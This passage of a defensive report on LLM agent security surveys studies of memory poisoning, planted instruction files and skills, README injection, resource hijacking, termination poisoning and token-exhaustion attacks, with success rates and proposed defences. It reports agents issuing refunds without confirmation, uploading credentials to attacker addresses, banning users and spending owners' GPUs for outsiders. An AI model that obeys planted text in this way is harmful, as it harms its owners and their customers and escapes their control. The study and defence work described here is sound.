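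The study used only one model. Its 27% figure isn't a rate of wrongful payments, because a later answer that repeated a planted claim could count as following it. However, the study presented planted emails and web pages in a block labelled as external, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted, and a real harness may give no such warning.

Huang and colleagues got much higher rates on OpenClaw. They hid a rule in quiz questions that a user gave the agent, such as inviting the attacker to every new calendar event. They made 360 samples as plain text, PDFs and images, and tested OpenClaw and Claude Code with three models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3-Max. OpenClaw saved the rule in 73.7% of trials on average, and Claude Code in 66.9%. In a new session with a task the rule applied to, OpenClaw followed it 55.5% of the time and Claude Code 81.7%. These later tests appear to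 have started with the rule already in memory, so the whole attack would work in roughly 41% of attempts on OpenClaw and 55% on Claude Code. The email, calendar, documents and forms were simulated files.

Both agents saved the rule far more often from plain text than from images. OpenClaw saved it from 99.4% of the plain-text samples and 54.5% of the images, and Claude Code from 91.4% and 47.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that plain text goes straight into the task, whereas the agent has to open an image or PDF with a tool, which makes it more likely to treat the contents as untrusted. The hidden rule was phrased as if the user had written it. Claude Code saved the rule in 83.0% of trials with that phrasing, compared with 48.1% with impersonal wording.

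Planted rules do not reliably fade with use. After five harmless sessions, Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed a planted calendar rule 93.3% of the time, down from 96.7%. OpenClaw's rate for an email rule fell from 36.7% to 10.0%, but rates did not decline consistently across tasks.

### Instruction files, skills and tool descriptions

Memory is only one place where an agent keeps text that it later acts on. OpenClaw also has files that describe its owner and its rules of conduct, and a library of skills, each with a written description and sometimes a script. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) planted text in all of these places on a live OpenClaw installation connected to Gmail, Stripe (in test mode) and the computer's files. They tried to cause 12 kinds of harm, including refunds, leaked medical records and deleted emails, and counted an attack as successful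 only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded once the text was planted.

| Model | Nothing planted | Long-term memory | Instruction files | Skill description | Skill script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 98.3% | 93.1% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 100% | 91.5% | 40.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 85.0% | 76.2% | 35.0% | 77.1% |
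| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 80.0% | 60.8% | 3.3% | 100% |

One of the cases closely resembles Carla's. The researchers had the agent record a false habit of issuing refunds, and in a later session asked for the usual round of refunds. The agent refunded a batch of charges without asking for confirmation. Without the false memory, it treated the same request as a serious financial action and asked first. The planted note made an unusual request look normal without telling the agent to do anything.

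Planted instruction files change whom the agent trusts. In one case, the owner's profile listed an attacker's web address as the backup location, and the agent uploaded credentials there when asked for a backup. It still identified the credentials as sensitive but treated the destination as approved by the owner.

Opus 4.6 almost always resisted harmful text in a skill's description but ran every harmful script. A script runs directly on the computer, usually without the model reading it first, so a more careful model helps little. Wang and colleagues recommend signed code, sandboxes and monitoring for skills.

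The researchers planted the text by sending requests through Telegram, a chat service that an owner would also use to talk to the agent. Their results therefore show how much damage planted text can do and how readily an agent edits its own files when asked to in a message, but not how often an email from Carla would succeed.

The description of a tool can also carry an attack. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that a model reads tool descriptions before it calls any tool, and that the descriptions can affect which tool it chooses. A malicious tool can therefore influence the agent without running. *Takedown* (2025) lists other entry points for coding agents, including rule files and even the names of files in a directory, which the agent may see without opening the files. When Ana adds a tool, she lets its publisher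 put text in the assistant's context. She can read the description at installation and have the harness reject the tool if the description later changes.

### A link that an outsider can edit

In case study 10 of *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues describe how a researcher persuaded Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to help write a "constitution", a set of rules for managing the Discord server. The document was a shared page on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and the researcher could still edit it. Ash saved a link to the page in its memory file, rather than the rules themselves, and treated the page as a source of instructions.

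The researcher then added holidays on which Ash had to behave in particular ways. On one, Ash had to get other agents to shut down, and it tried to do this by sending the agent Flux a manipulative email. Another allowed Ash to send emails on request without permission. The researcher also added a list of banned members with alleged reasons, and when asked to enforce it, Ash removed people from the server, including other researchers. Ash also passed the link on to another agent, Jarvis, without being asked.

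Shapira and colleagues think the holidays aroused less suspicion than plain rules would have. Their failed attacks fit this explanation, since an agent in the study refused every fake administrator tag. But the researchers didn't test the same instruction both as a holiday and as a plain rule.

The link in Ash's memory stayed the same while the page it linked to changed. Checking new memory entries would have shown one harmless web address, and comparing the file with an older version would have shown no difference. The harness could instead save a dated copy of the page, or treat the page as outside text each time the agent opens it.

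### Installation documents

An attacker can plant instructions in project documentation without access to the agent's memory. Most software projects have a README, a file that explains how to install and use them, and a coding agent that installs the software is supposed to follow it. In *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026), researchers added instructions to 500 real README files that would send a private file to an outside server. They tested Anthropic's computer-use agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In the most successful conditions, the file reached the server in up to 85% of trials.

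In 46% to 79% of trials, four other models (GPT-4o, Gemini Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an open-weight OpenAI model) called a simulated function that would have leaked data. All of these models are old, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The attack succeeded because an agent has to follow installation instructions to install anything, and that is still true.

People who read the same files did no better. Kao and colleagues asked 15 people to review three READMEs each and improve their clarity, and none of them identified the planted instructions as suspicious. This task is closer to how developers usually read a README than to a security review. Readers looking for attacks would probably find more.

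Automatic detectors did better than the study's summary suggests. With a very short prompt, GPT-4o flagged 90% of the files with planted instructions and none of the harmless ones. When the instructions were behind a link in the README, it flagged only 30%. All the detection rates are multiples of 10%, so the test may have used very few files. Kao and colleagues suggest letting agents follow at most one level of links, but in their own small trials an instruction one link away worked at least as often as one in the README. A sandbox was more reliable. When another agent, OpenDevin, tried to send the file, its sandbox blocked the outgoing traffic.

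### Reviewing what the agent saves

An owner could put the same kind of detector in front of the memory file. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors designed for prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 67.7% of the memory attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84.4% of the attacks with telltale signs such as commands, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary information. Adapting it to memory attacks didn't help. Carla's rule is similarly hard to detect, since a genuine policy could have the same wording.

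Dash and colleagues conclude that the check should consider what the agent may store, as well as whether the text looks malicious. The simplest check is a narrow policy on what to save. For example, Ana could let the assistant save delivery addresses and contact preferences but nothing about who qualifies for a refund. OpenClaw saves less and had lower rates, which gives this idea some support, but Dash and colleagues haven't tested their proposals.

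Warning an agent not to save planted rules works much better for some file formats than others. Huang and colleagues added a reminder, before and after the user's request, not to save rules from outside sources without the user's confirmation. In the calendar test on Claude Code, the share of PDFs that led to a saved rule fell from 83.3% to 6.7%, but for plain text it fell only from 96.7% to 84.4%. The reminder also told the agent to ask before sharing information because of a stored rule. This had almost no effect: once the rule was in memory, Claude Code followed it 96.7% of the time with or without the reminder. The agent may have taken the stored rule as the user's own wish.

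### Separating facts from instructions

Ana could keep facts and instructions in separate stores and have the assistant follow only the instructions. This would stop a saved command, but Carla's rule is a statement about her orders, so a model that sorts notes by their wording could easily file it as a fact. The assistant would then use it to decide whom to pay.

*PerMIT* (2026) instead separates text by source, with facts from authenticated sources in one zone and claims from untrusted sources in another. The model that acts for the user sees an untrusted claim only as a handle, a reference that doesn't contain the text. If the user confirms the claim, the system makes a new trusted copy and leaves the original marked as untrusted. This keeps Carla's words away from the model until somebody approves them, but if a tired employee confirms her rule by mistake, it still becomes a trusted fact.

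It is still worth storing company rules separately. If the refund policy is in a file that only Ana can edit, and the code that authorises refunds reads only that file, a note in the assistant's memory can't change which claims qualify. The assistant may still try to issue a refund under Carla's rule, but the code will reject it if the policy doesn't allow it.

### Labels that survive a summary

For memory that affects less predictable work, the harness needs to record the origin of each entry and keep that record when a model rewrites the text. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, notes that provenance is usually lost first when an agent consolidates its notes, because one summary replaces many entries that had sources. The content can remain after the record of its source is gone. *MemPoison* (2026) describes planted text that gets through a memory system that selects and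 rewrites what it stores.

Labels also have to persist across sessions. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that saves a confidential forecast in one session and puts it in a report in another. A tracker that followed data only within a session detected the report but had no record of where the forecast came from. Storing the label with the saved forecast solves this.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a rule for summaries. Let *O*(*q*) be the sources that support a claim *q* in memory, and let *A* be the level of authority of a source or claim. Then

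*A*(*q*) ≤ min *A*(*o*) over all *o* ∈ *O*(*q*).

A claim can have no more authority than its least authoritative source, unless the platform has recorded an approval for that user, target and kind of action. If the assistant summarises Carla's email together with the staff manual, her rule keeps the authority level of her email. Ordinary code then compares that level with the risk of the proposed action. The code doesn't read the text, so persuasive wording can't affect the result.

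The hard part is working out which sources support which claim. *AgentKernel* (2026) compares two approaches. The harness can give everything from a session the label of the session's least trusted source, which is safe but makes the labels nearly useless for an interactive agent. It can instead label each item separately, which preserves more useful notes but can go wrong if an attacker writes text that obscures where a claim came from. *AgentKernel* labels items separately and relies on a list of permitted actions to limit the damage from labelling mistakes.

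*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) describes a defence that labels whole sessions. Once an agent reads outside email or retrieves a note labelled untrusted, the session becomes untrusted. Every note from that session permanently gets the same label, and the agent can no longer use tools that send data out. If Ana added refunds to the restricted tools, Carla's note could never lead to a refund. But the assistant reads customers' email in most sessions, so nearly all its notes would be untrusted and it could rarely pay refunds.

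Labelling items separately would restrict the assistant less than labelling whole sessions, but a check that traces only the arguments of a call could miss Carla's rule. Her account number comes from the company's database and the amount from her order, so both have a trusted source. Her email influenced only the decision to pay. To catch that influence, the harness has to record every note the assistant consulted when deciding, which brings back much of the restriction of labelling whole sessions.

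### Expiry and rollback

Some planted text will get past these checks, so the owner also needs a way to remove it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) observes that defences typically check an entry only when the agent writes it, and calls for integrity checks, version history, expiry and rollback, as in databases. Integrity checks show whether an entry has changed since the agent saved it, so they wouldn't flag Carla's note, which was false from the start and never changed.

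If notes expired after a week, Carla's rule would have expired before the staff member asked about the claims. But the assistant would also forget every customer's contact preferences, and Carla could plant the rule again with another email. A shorter limit for notes from outside sources, with no limit for notes from staff, would have fewer drawbacks, but it requires the origin labels.

Rollback means restoring the memory to an earlier state, and it has to cover whatever the agent derived from the planted text. HERMES, for example, revises its skills after using them. Dash and colleagues explain that it treats any step that ran without an error as validated, so later versions build on a planted step. Deleting the original note would leave those versions in place. *MemLineage* (2026) uses signed memory entries and, according to *Always-On Agents*, also records which entries an agent derived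 from which others. Ana could use such a record to find everything that came from Carla's email. The record would also have to cover any other agents that share the memory, and rolling back the memory would not recover the money.

### What an agent can still learn

The surest way to keep planted text out of an agent's files is to stop the agent from changing them. Wang and colleagues tested a weaker measure, instructing the agent to be cautious about changing memory and instruction files and to wait for the owner's approval. They compared attack requests with legitimate requests of the same form, such as recording a real refund policy. The table shows how often the agent made the change.

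| Model | Attack, no protection | Attack, protected | Legitimate, no protection | Legitimate, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.6% | 16.8% | 100% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% | 0% | 100% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0% | 100% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 10.0% |

The paper's headline figure, that protection blocks up to 97% of injections, matches the drop for GPT-5.4. On average, protection cut the success rate of attacks from 87% to 5%, but it also cut the success rate of legitimate updates from 100% to about 6%. With protection on, Sonnet 4.5 accepted a slightly larger share of the attacks than of the legitimate updates.

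Wang and colleagues overstate somewhat when they conclude that protection effectively freezes the agent's ability to learn. They measured whether the files had changed by the end of the planting stage, so an agent that stopped to ask for approval, as instructed, would count as having blocked the update. The agent could still learn if its owner approved the update, but the owner would have to review every change. People have overlooked planted instructions in README files, so there is reason to doubt that such reviews would catch much, especially when most of the changes are harmless.

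An agent that learns from use faces this trade-off because useful and planted memories both work by changing what the agent does later. If an attacker imitates a genuine update well enough, the agent can't tell them apart by their wording. Wang and colleagues made the distinction as hard as possible by giving the attack and legitimate requests the same form. Their result shows that models can't make the distinction from text alone, but a harness with a record of who sent each request might still be able to.

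*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes such a record as the basis for "origin-bound authority". The harness assigns each entry an origin based on the channel it came through, never on its content. The agent can save text from outside, but that text can't cause a consequential action unless a trusted source independently supports it or the user authorises that specific action. The assistant could then learn a preference from a staff member without review, and keep Carla's rule as a claim she made.

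This eases the trade-off much more when the owner and the attacker use different channels than when they share one. If a staff member pastes Carla's email into the chat, Carla's words arrive through the user's channel, and agents in the tests by Huang and colleagues saved pasted text more readily than any other format. A single label for all users would also give Ben's notes the same authority as Ana's, so a shared assistant has to record which user supplied each note.

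Much of what Ana wants the assistant to learn comes from outsiders. A customer's new address, for example, is useful only if the assistant eventually sends something there. With origin-bound authority, the assistant can save the address at once, but someone has to confirm it before the assistant acts on it. The owner therefore reviews only the entries the assistant is about to act on, rather than every change to the memory.

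Under origin-bound authority, untrusted entries can also still affect the agent's answers, as its designers acknowledge. The assistant could no longer pay Carla because of her rule, but it could tell a support employee that her orders don't need a return, and the employee might then approve the refund. The assistant's answer should therefore state that the rule came from Carla's own email.

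## Keeping outsiders from spending the agent's resources

Carla's other email got her training job onto the company's GPUs without relying on a false memory. Preventing this kind of hijacking requires establishing whom the work is for. Limiting the amount of work helps more against resource exhaustion than against hijacking, because it reduces the harm from exhaustion no matter who asked for the work.

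### Asking for a resource and asking the agent to use it

An agent that refuses to hand over a password or key may still use it for a stranger. *Beyond Direct Access* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens, using a benchmark of 300 scenarios, each with a resource, its normal use and an attacker's goal. A language model wrote three attack prompts for each scenario, 900 in total. The agent ran on OpenClaw with simulated services that recorded its actions, and received one message per case.

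The scenarios cover six categories of resource, with names taken partly from psychology and sociology. The last column gives the lowest and highest attack success rates (ASR) among four models: GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Category | What it includes | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Processors, storage, bandwidth | 55.3–82.4% |
| Condition | Keys, tokens and permissions | 80.0–94.7% |
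| Energy | Quotas, running time, cloud budgets | 79.3–93.9% |
| Social and symbolic | Official accounts, authorship, authority | 60.0–85.3% |
| Information and knowledge | Private code, internal documents | 87.3–97.9% |
| Interaction | Team chat, company email, approval workflows | 58.0–96.0% |

Reading private documents for a stranger is more like privilege escalation than spending the agent's resources, so the material and energy categories are the best guide to Carla's training job.

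In a paired test, Zeng and colleagues kept the resource, the attacker's goal and the tools the same but changed the request. In one version the attacker asked for the resource itself or a means of controlling it, and in the other the attacker asked the agent to use the resource on their behalf.

| Model | ASR, asking for the resource | ASR, asking the agent to use it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.6% | 89.6% |
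| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.4% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.6% | 70.0% |

The gap fits the earlier finding that agents mostly refuse requests that look like wrongdoing. Asking for a key looks more like theft than asking for a model evaluation, which looks like work. The gap may also arise partly because an agent has no practical way to hand over a GPU. Asking for the resource itself succeeded in 12.1% to 20.7% of cases when the resource was knowledge, which an agent can hand over as text, compared with at most 7.4% in any other category.

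With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, switching the harness from OpenClaw to Codex lowered the ASR only somewhat, from 84.1% to 72.3%. Codex ran with its approval prompts turned off. Zeng and colleagues also tried the attack on agents they had deployed on two real services. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, an agent used its paid model account to run an evaluation for an outsider without revealing the account's key. In a group on Lark, a workplace chat service, an agent used its GPU to fine-tune a model for an outsider. These two cases show that the attack can work outside a simulation, but they don't establish how often it does.

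The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, for two reasons. Fixed rules decided most outcomes and GPT-5.5 judged the rest, but it rechecked only the cases it had first labelled safe, so rechecking could only raise the ASR. The three prompts in each scenario share a goal, so the 900 prompts provide less evidence than 900 unrelated ones would. Neither problem could plausibly explain a gap of more than 60 points.

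### Whether the agents knew who was authorised

An agent can misjudge a requester's rights only if it has some information about those rights. The appendices to *Beyond Direct Access* don't mention the unprotected agent being given the requester's identity or a list of authorised people. The agent received each attack prompt word for word as an ordinary user message, and on OpenClaw the user is normally the owner.

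Some prompts may have revealed that the sender was an attacker. Zeng and colleagues don't print the prompts, but the instructions for their defence warn about claims such as "I am authorized", which suggests that some attackers made them. The agents also stopped a few attacks over safety or authorisation, so at least some requests looked suspicious.

In many cases, though, the model probably had no way to tell the attacker from the owner, and agreeing to run a training job for someone who appears to be the owner isn't a mistake in reasoning. The high success rates therefore mainly show that an agent without information about its requesters will work for almost anyone. They are weaker evidence of how well a model would use that information if it had it. For Ana, this makes the problem easier to fix, because her harness already identifies the logged-in employee.

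### Attacks that failed without a refusal

Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest attack success rate, but it was also the least likely to refuse. Zeng and colleagues sorted the failed attacks by cause. One cause was a safety block, meaning that the agent refused, asked for confirmation or otherwise responded to a concern about safety or authorisation. The last column shows the share of all attacks stopped by safety blocks, which is the share of attacks that failed multiplied by the share of those failures due to safety blocks.

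| Model | Attacks that failed | Failures due to a safety block | All attacks stopped by a safety block |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.4% | 50.7% | about 5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.9% | 50.7% | about 8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 17.2% | 52.0% | about 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.0% | 4.8% | about 1% |

In 83.3% of failed attacks on Gemini, the agent never used the resource and didn't clearly refuse either. In another 11.3%, it tried to use the resource and failed. Someone choosing a model by ASR alone would pick Gemini, although GPT-5.5 stopped attacks for safety reasons nearly four times as often. If attacks fail because a model doesn't carry out the task, a more capable later version may be more dangerous.

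### ResGate's check on the requester

Zeng and colleagues propose a defence called ResGate, which checks a request in two stages before the agent starts work.

First, a small language model reads the request and fills in a form. The form records whether the request involves a valuable resource, which of the six categories the resource belongs to, and what the requester wants done with it, such as reading its status, consuming it or transferring it. Requests that involve no valuable resource go straight to the agent.

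Ordinary code then looks up the category, the action and the requester's identity in a fixed list of permissions. The identity comes from the harness, so a claim of authority in the message has no effect. The code rejects anything the list doesn't permit, along with any form it can't read. Neither the model nor the agent's tools can change the list.

The table shows the results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on OpenClaw. The task success rate (TSR) is the share of 900 legitimate tasks that the agent completed.

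| Category | ASR, no defence | ASR, ResGate | TSR, no defence | TSR, ResGate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 76.9% | 12.7% | 85.3% | 97.3% |
| Condition | 92.0% | 32.7% | 98.7% | 90.0% |
| Energy | 93.9% | 19.3% | 93.3% | 94.7% |
| Social and symbolic | 85.3% | 6.0% | 82.0% | 88.7% |
| Information and knowledge | 87.3% | 58.7% | 88.0% | 87.3% |
| Interaction | 68.9% | 12.0% | 95.3% | 78.0% |
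| Average | 84.1% | 23.6% | 90.4% | 89.3% |

With ResGate, average TSR fell by only 1.1 points, but the changes by task type were larger. TSR fell by 17 points on communication tasks and rose by 12 on material tasks. A filter that can only reject requests shouldn't make an agent better at its work, so something else probably differed between the runs. The true loss from ResGate could therefore be larger than 1.1 points.

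ResGate was least effective at protecting knowledge, where 58.7% of attacks still succeeded. One possible reason is that its permissions let anyone read the status of any resource. Reading a GPU's status is harmless, but the first-stage model may treat a request to look something up in internal documents as equally harmless, even though answering it would reveal internal information to an outsider.

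Zeng and colleagues calculated the ASR figures for ResGate without rerunning the agent. They took the 750 attacks that had succeeded without a defence and counted those that ResGate would have let through, a little over 200. This count misses attacks that had failed once but might succeed on another try. They also didn't rewrite the attacks to get past the first-stage model, although an attacker who can make that model output that no resource is involved avoids the second stage entirely.

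A more basic problem is that the test made attacks easy to tell from legitimate tasks. Every attacker was anonymous, and every legitimate task came from one authenticated owner with permission to do everything. A rule that rejected all anonymous requests would have stopped every attack without blocking any legitimate task. ResGate is meant to improve on that rule by serving strangers who make harmless requests, but the test included no such requests.

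Ana would also need to define the categories more consistently. The benchmark puts GPUs under material resources and quotas under energy, while ResGate's instructions put GPUs under energy, quotas under condition and money under material. The mismatch made no difference in the test because every category had the same permissions. It would matter if Ana allowed engineers to use GPUs but not to issue refunds.

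With suitable permissions, ResGate would reject Ben's request for a $180 refund. It wouldn't reliably stop Carla's training job, because it checks only the message that starts a task. If a staff member asks the assistant to sort the mailbox, ResGate approves that request before the assistant opens Carla's email, so the GPU call itself still needs a check.

### Defences that refuse legitimate work too

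Zeng and colleagues compared ResGate with three other defences on the same agent. Prompt Defense adds a written resource policy to the agent's standing instructions. AgentDoG is a framework for monitoring agents' behaviour. LlamaFirewall is an open-source set of safeguards. They tested its AlignmentCheck component, which uses a model to check for signs that an agent has departed from the user's goal.

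| Defence | ASR | TSR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 90.4% |
| AgentDoG | 83.0% | 85.9% |
| Prompt Defense | 57.1% | 64.6% |
| LlamaFirewall | 55.1% | 65.4% |
| ResGate | 23.6% | 89.3% |

Prompt Defense lowered the ASR by 27 points and the TSR by 26, so it reduced legitimate work almost as much as successful attacks. AgentDoG lowered the TSR by more than the ASR. LlamaFirewall's averages are similar to Prompt Defense's, but its results varied widely by category. For keys and permissions, it cut the ASR from 92.0% to 48.7%, and the agent still completed 92.0% of legitimate tasks. For official accounts and authorship, the agent completed only 35.3% of legitimate tasks.

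Checking the agent's actions against the user's goal is poorly suited to stopping hijacking, because the attacker here is the user and the agent does what that user wants. ResGate also had the advantage of receiving a trusted identity for the requester. *Beyond Direct Access* doesn't say whether the other defences received one, so the comparison is stronger evidence for the value of knowing the requester than for the value of ResGate's particular design.

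### A nine-day loop that cost about a dollar

Knowing who made a request helps less when the request is permitted but starts work that never ends. In case study 4 of *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al.), agents kept exchanging messages for nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. That would cost $1.20 even at a high price of $20 per million tokens.

The loop therefore cost little, but nothing in the system was set to end it. The lack of a limit would have mattered much more if each message had started a GPU job or if the agents had replied every second. An expiry date would have stopped this loop, but a spending limit would not have caught it, because about 6,700 tokens a day looks like ordinary use.

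OpenClaw gives agents two ways to keep working without a new request. Scheduled jobs run at set times, and a "heartbeat" starts a turn every 30 minutes by default. In each heartbeat turn, the agent works through a checklist that it can edit. An item left on the checklist can cause 48 turns a day indefinitely. In the study, both mechanisms were unreliable and the agents rarely used them unprompted, which probably limited the waste.

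Outsiders can also use up an agent's storage. In case study 5, a researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to keep a record of their exchanges, then sent it emails with large attachments until its email service stopped working. Each action was a normal use of the mailbox, and a token limit would not have prevented the failure.

### Agents that cannot tell when they are done

An agent usually stops when its model decides that the task is complete. The model reads web pages, documents and tool results before deciding, so text in them can influence the decision. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "termination poisoning" for planting text to manipulate this decision. The text may misstate how much of the task is done, claim that some authority requires more checking, add subtasks that lead to further subtasks, or reward the agent for continuing.

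They first tested ten fixed strategies on eight models, with 60 research tasks and simulated tools. They measured the step amplification factor

*T*′ / *T*,

where *T* is the number of steps the agent takes normally and *T*′ the number under attack. The average was 2.33. Some combinations had no effect, and a few even shortened the task.

In some cases, the number of steps grew less when the agent could check its answer. Text that claimed authority multiplied the steps by 3.58 on technology questions but by 1.68 on mathematics. History questions, which have no obvious point at which the research is complete, were the most vulnerable overall.

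LoopTrap, the automated attack, tests how a model responds to a few simple probes, writes text to suit the model and the task, and revises the text after failures. It raised the average amplification to 3.57, with a peak of 25. Gemini 3 Pro seemed fairly resistant to the fixed strategies, at 1.74, but had the highest average of all the models under LoopTrap, at 4.31. An owner who tested it only with fixed attacks would have underestimated the risk.

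LoopTrap at least doubled the number of steps for 86.3% of the combinations of model and task. It had 20 rounds per combination, with up to three attempts in each, so 86.3% isn't the chance that a single planted page works. It also analysed the agent's record of each failed attempt. An outsider normally can't see that record, so a real attacker would have to practise on a copy of the agent.

Xu and colleagues call the result unbounded execution and cite an article for the claim that a looping agent can use up thousands of dollars of computing in an afternoon. In their own measurements, a task takes several times as long, which is a nuisance for one request but becomes a serious cost over thousands of them. They suggest having an independent module check progress against objective criteria, but they haven't tested one.

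### Long tool chains

A malicious tool can make an agent do far more work than planted text did in *LoopTrap*. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. In the attack, the tool makes the agent call it several times and write a long argument for each call before it returns the correct answer.

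A limit on the length of each model response doesn't prevent this. If one response can contain at most *M* tokens and the agent makes *n* calls, the calls can use up to

*nM*

tokens. In the experiments *M* was 16,384, so six calls could use about 98,000.

Across six models and two sets of simple tasks, the average query used between 57,000 and 90,000 output tokens under attack, compared with 87 to 1,298 normally. The largest increase was 658-fold, partly because the normal query used so few tokens. At $20 per million tokens, that query's output cost rose from less than a fifth of a cent to about $1.15. A thousand such queries would cost more than $1,100, and the longer conversations would add input costs.

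The agent made the long tool calls and still completed the user's task in 76% to 96% of cases, so an owner who judged it by its answers would see little wrong. Filters for unusual text missed the attack, and models that reviewed the whole exchange for unsafe content flagged fewer than 3% of cases. This is unsurprising, because the exchange was harmful only in its length.

Zhou and colleagues also tried limits on tokens and tool calls per session. They report that the limits capped resource use but didn't stop the attack, which expanded to use most of what they allowed. That result is a failure for someone who wants to detect malicious tools, but it is still valuable for Ana because a budget is meant to cap the loss from attacks she doesn't detect.

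The tests used a simulated agent and tasks that needed only one tool. The attacker also has to control a tool that the owner has installed, so choosing tools carefully prevents much of this risk. A trusted tool can still change owners or behave differently after an update.

### Inflated reasoning

An agent can also waste time without making many extra calls. In *OTora*, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) induced agents to visit an attacker-controlled page containing a hard reasoning problem. The page also affected the agent's reasoning in later steps. Because the agent carries its history into each step, one visit could slow down the rest of the task.

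| Model, shopping agent | Time, normal | Time, attacked | Increase in reasoning tokens | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 s | 170 s | 5.1× | 92% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30 s | 325 s | 9.7× | 95% | 96.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28 s | 310 s | 9.1× | 96.0% | 96.3% |

Li and colleagues kept the answers correct because a wrong action might trigger a safeguard that ends the task. A customer who waits five minutes for a simple answer may give up, even if the answer is correct.

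With access to the model's internals, the best method got the agent to visit the page in 89% to 95% of cases. Through an ordinary API, it succeeded in 39% to 58%. Preparing the attack on the GPT-3.5 Turbo shopping agent took about 7 million tokens and $9.75 to find text that triggered the visit, and almost 20 million more tokens to find an effective page. That expense makes sense if many agents will read the same page, or if the attacker cares more about the delay than about the bill. These are old models, and the results don't show how current ones would respond.

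Li and colleagues discuss budgets, filters and monitoring but don't measure any of them. They point out that a tight budget cuts off difficult but legitimate work, while a loose one still lets a patient attacker consume the agent's resources. No single limit avoids both problems, so different kinds of work need different limits.

### A budget for Ana's assistant

Suppose that 20 employees use Ana's assistant, that an ordinary task takes 20,000 tokens, and that the hardest legitimate tasks take nearly 200,000. The assistant also replies to customers' emails automatically, with the customer as the requester. Ana assumes prices of $20 per million tokens and $3 per GPU-hour and sets these limits:

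| Limit | Model tokens | GPU-hours | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 200,000 | 4 | $600 |
| One employee, per day | 400,000 | 8 for engineers, none for others | $1,000 for support staff, none for others |
| One customer, per day | 50,000 | None | None |
| All customers, per day | 1 million | None | None |
| Everyone together, per day | 5 million | 24 | $2,000 |

The assistant can spend at most $100 on tokens, $72 on GPUs and $2,000 on refunds per day, or $2,172 in total. The daily refund limit is needed because the $200 cap applies to each refund and doesn't limit their total. Most of the remaining exposure comes from refunds, so lowering the daily refund limit would protect Ana more than any refinement of the token limits.

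A limit of "none" acts as an access rule, so Carla's email can't start a GPU job in her own name, however small. But if an engineer asks the assistant to go through the mailbox, the assistant could run her job on the engineer's allowance. The engineer's limit then caps the theft at four hours in one task. Preventing the theft requires checking whether the company approved the job.

Ana should set lower limits for simple tasks. A malicious tool that adds 80,000 tokens stays well below a 200,000-token limit, and so does a fivefold increase in the reasoning for an ordinary task. She can choose the lower limits from records of normal use. If looking up an order never takes more than 10,000 tokens or one minute, those are better limits for a lookup. A task that reaches its limit should go to a person with the work done so far, because restarting it automatically would give the attacker a second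 budget.

The harness has to enforce these limits before tokens are used. If 30 tasks start at once and each checks only that the daily total is still below 5 million tokens, all 30 can pass and together use 6 million. The harness can prevent this by reserving each task's maximum at the start and releasing what the task doesn't use. It should also count tokens used by helper agents and follow-up messages toward the original task's limit. Otherwise, two agents that keep messaging each other get a new allowance with every message.

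Background jobs need an end date as well as a spending limit. Ana could have every scheduled job expire after 24 hours unless a person renews it, and have any jobs that job creates expire at the same time. With this rule, the nine-day loop would have ended after one day, having used about 6,700 tokens, or 13 cents' worth. The agent must not be able to renew its own jobs or edit their end dates.

### A stop condition outside the model

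A budget ends a task that has gone wrong, but ideally a task ends as soon as the work is finished. For some tasks, ordinary code can detect when that happens. If a staff member asks the assistant to deal with 12 emails, the harness can stop the assistant when the mail system shows that each email has either a reply or a flag for human attention. A statement in an email that the job is only 60% complete can't affect this check.

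The better results on mathematics in *LoopTrap* give some reason to expect this to help, though the models there still judged their own progress. An outside check must also use records that an attacker can't write. The malicious tools in *Beyond Max Tokens* reported steady progress while withholding the result, so a harness that relied on a tool's progress messages would have let them continue.

Open-ended work has no such condition. If Ana asks the assistant to find out why complaints have increased, no record shows when it has looked hard enough. She can require visible progress instead, for example by stopping the task if the assistant goes ten steps without opening a new complaint or adding to its report. An attacker could supply enough new material to keep such a task going, so it still needs a budget. The progress rule may also stop an agent that is thinking through a hard case.

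### How a shared limit can deny service

A budget limits how much money Ana can lose, but an attacker can use it up to block other people from using the assistant. Suppose she had set only the per-task limit and the shared daily limit. One requester could use up the day's 5 million tokens with 25 tasks of 200,000 each. Ana would lose $100, and the assistant would be unavailable to everyone else until the next day.

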